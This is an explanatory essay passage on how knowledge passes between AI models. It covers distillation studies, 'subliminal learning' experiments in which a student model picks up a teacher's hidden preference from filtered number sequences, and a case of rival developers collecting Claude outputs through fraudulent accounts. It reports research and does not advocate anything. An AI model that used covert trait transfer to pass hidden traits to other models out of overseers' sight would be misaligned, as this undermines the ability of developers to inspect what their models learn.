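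A model trained on another model's work also picks up its teacher's habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an open model that had learned to fix software from Sonnet's recorded work. The student used its teacher's full range of actions but varied them less. But how closely it copied the teacher was barely related to success. The student's successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use, and its failed runs shared 19.3%.

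What a student learns depends on the kind of distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores each token by how likely it would have been to write it. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested this with teachers that were further-trained copies of the student. In the tests with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, one teacher had learned every new fact but solved under 1% of problems that required combining facts in an unfamiliar branching pattern. Another solved all of those problems but had learned none of the new facts. The student picked up the skill but not the facts. A likely reason is that a student rarely writes a fact it has never seen, so the teacher has no chance to score it highly. Ordinary distillation can pass on facts because the teacher writes the text, and the student learns from it much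 as it would from a book.

Companies often don't want their models used to train other models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Hanson had imagined an industry that shared by trading and agreeing on standards. Some sharing works that way, but a rival can also learn from a model by asking it questions.

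### Hidden traits and the need for a common start

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can pick up traits those outputs don't appear to contain, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, a teacher told to love owls continued sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers removed any answer that contained anything but numbers, trained a student on the rest, and asked it for its favourite animal. One small OpenAI model named the owl about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. The effect mostly vanished when the teacher and student came from different base models.

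*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) refers to the original proof of why it helps for teacher and student to start with the same parameters. When they do, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't move the student away from the teacher. Roughly, training moved the teacher's parameters in some direction, and copying any of the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's parameters the same way.

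Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, studied the effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on the digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs. It could then identify 54.3% of real digits, compared with 10% by chance, even though its digit outputs had not been trained.

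In another set of runs with a shared start, the student reached 64.3%. When Chauhan and Shah replaced the weights in its output layer with random ones, accuracy fell to 9.3%. When the student learned from the average of five teachers with different starts, it reached 19.8%, even though the averaged signal carried as much information about the digits. This supports Yudkowsky's remark that the same source code isn't enough, because two networks running identical code can still be unable to use each other's signals if their random starting weights differ.

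In language models, the effect is less reliable than the first results suggested. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a network's weights and adds a trained correction to each grid of weights. The correction is the product of two thin grids, and the rank is the length of their shorter side. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 17 million. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the number experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at many ranks. A preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 22% at rank 256, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training.

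Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect is typically absent when training can change all the weights, and that it appears when those changes are restricted. They suggest that restricted training favors a simple change to the student that accounts for the teacher's numbers, and that adopting the teacher's preference may be such a change.

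A shared base may not be necessary either. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, still detected traits when the teacher and student came from different families, though the results were noisier and they had to subtract the effect of training on an ordinary teacher's data. Within one family, more data helped. The teacher's chosen animal stood out from all the others in 2 of 16 cases with 1,000 examples, and in 14 with 40,000. A student also improved at mathematics after training only on numbers from a teacher with extra mathematics training. These methods are far too weak to replace ordinary distillation, but they show that a little of what one model has learned can pass to a related model without being stated in words.

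### Who was right about the apple

The 2023 count decided this part of the debate for Hanson, on the grounds that developers had settled on similar designs, routinely reused trained networks, and could even average some of them. Several readers were surprised and would have decided it for Yudkowsky. They said developers mostly threw old models away and trained new ones from scratch, which someone who believed Hanson wouldn't have expected. One thought that two language models could hardly exchange anything except by training on each other's outputs. Another accepted that averaging works but considered it a huge obstacle that the networks must share a starting point.

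A defender of Hanson suggested that language models would gain little from exchanging knowledge because they are all trained on much the same text. People connect language models to image networks because each has something the other lacks. This explains only part of what the critics noticed, because a company that trains a new model from random parameters pays again for knowledge that an older model already had.

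Both sides can cite Kimi K2 as evidence. Moonshot took its design largely from DeepSeek, as Hanson would have predicted. But it trained K2's parameters from scratch, even though DeepSeek's were free to download. Yudkowsky expected developers to do this when computing was cheap enough. Moonshot did reuse learned content from its own model when it built the next version, K2.5, by continuing to train K2.

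On balance Hanson still did better, because so much learned content now passes between projects that were supposed to be incompatible. Yudkowsky was right that separately trained AIs store their knowledge in different internal forms, and that starting again from data is often easier than converting that knowledge. But he underestimated how useful human language would be. The two AIs in his example had to invent a common language starting from an apple, whereas language models learn one from people and can read whatever another model writes.

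### How quickly improvements reach open models

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. This is strong evidence that improvements don't stay with their owners, at least at the current pace. If AI projects were like separate species, the leaders' advantages should have lasted much longer.

The estimate can't show how open developers catch up. They may read published research, train on the closed models' answers, hire people who know the methods or find the same improvements themselves. Only some of these count as sharing, and independent discovery would suggest instead that the improvements are easy to find. Test scores may make the gap look smaller than it is, since developers can prepare for well-known tests and a model can match a rival's score while being less reliable in everyday work.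 The comparison also covers only released models, so a company with a much better model in internal use could be further ahead than the estimate suggests.

The four-month lag also comes from a period when people still direct most of the research, and it could matter far more once an AI improves itself. If the leader's ability doubled every week, it would double about seventeen times in four months, increasing by a factor of roughly 130,000.
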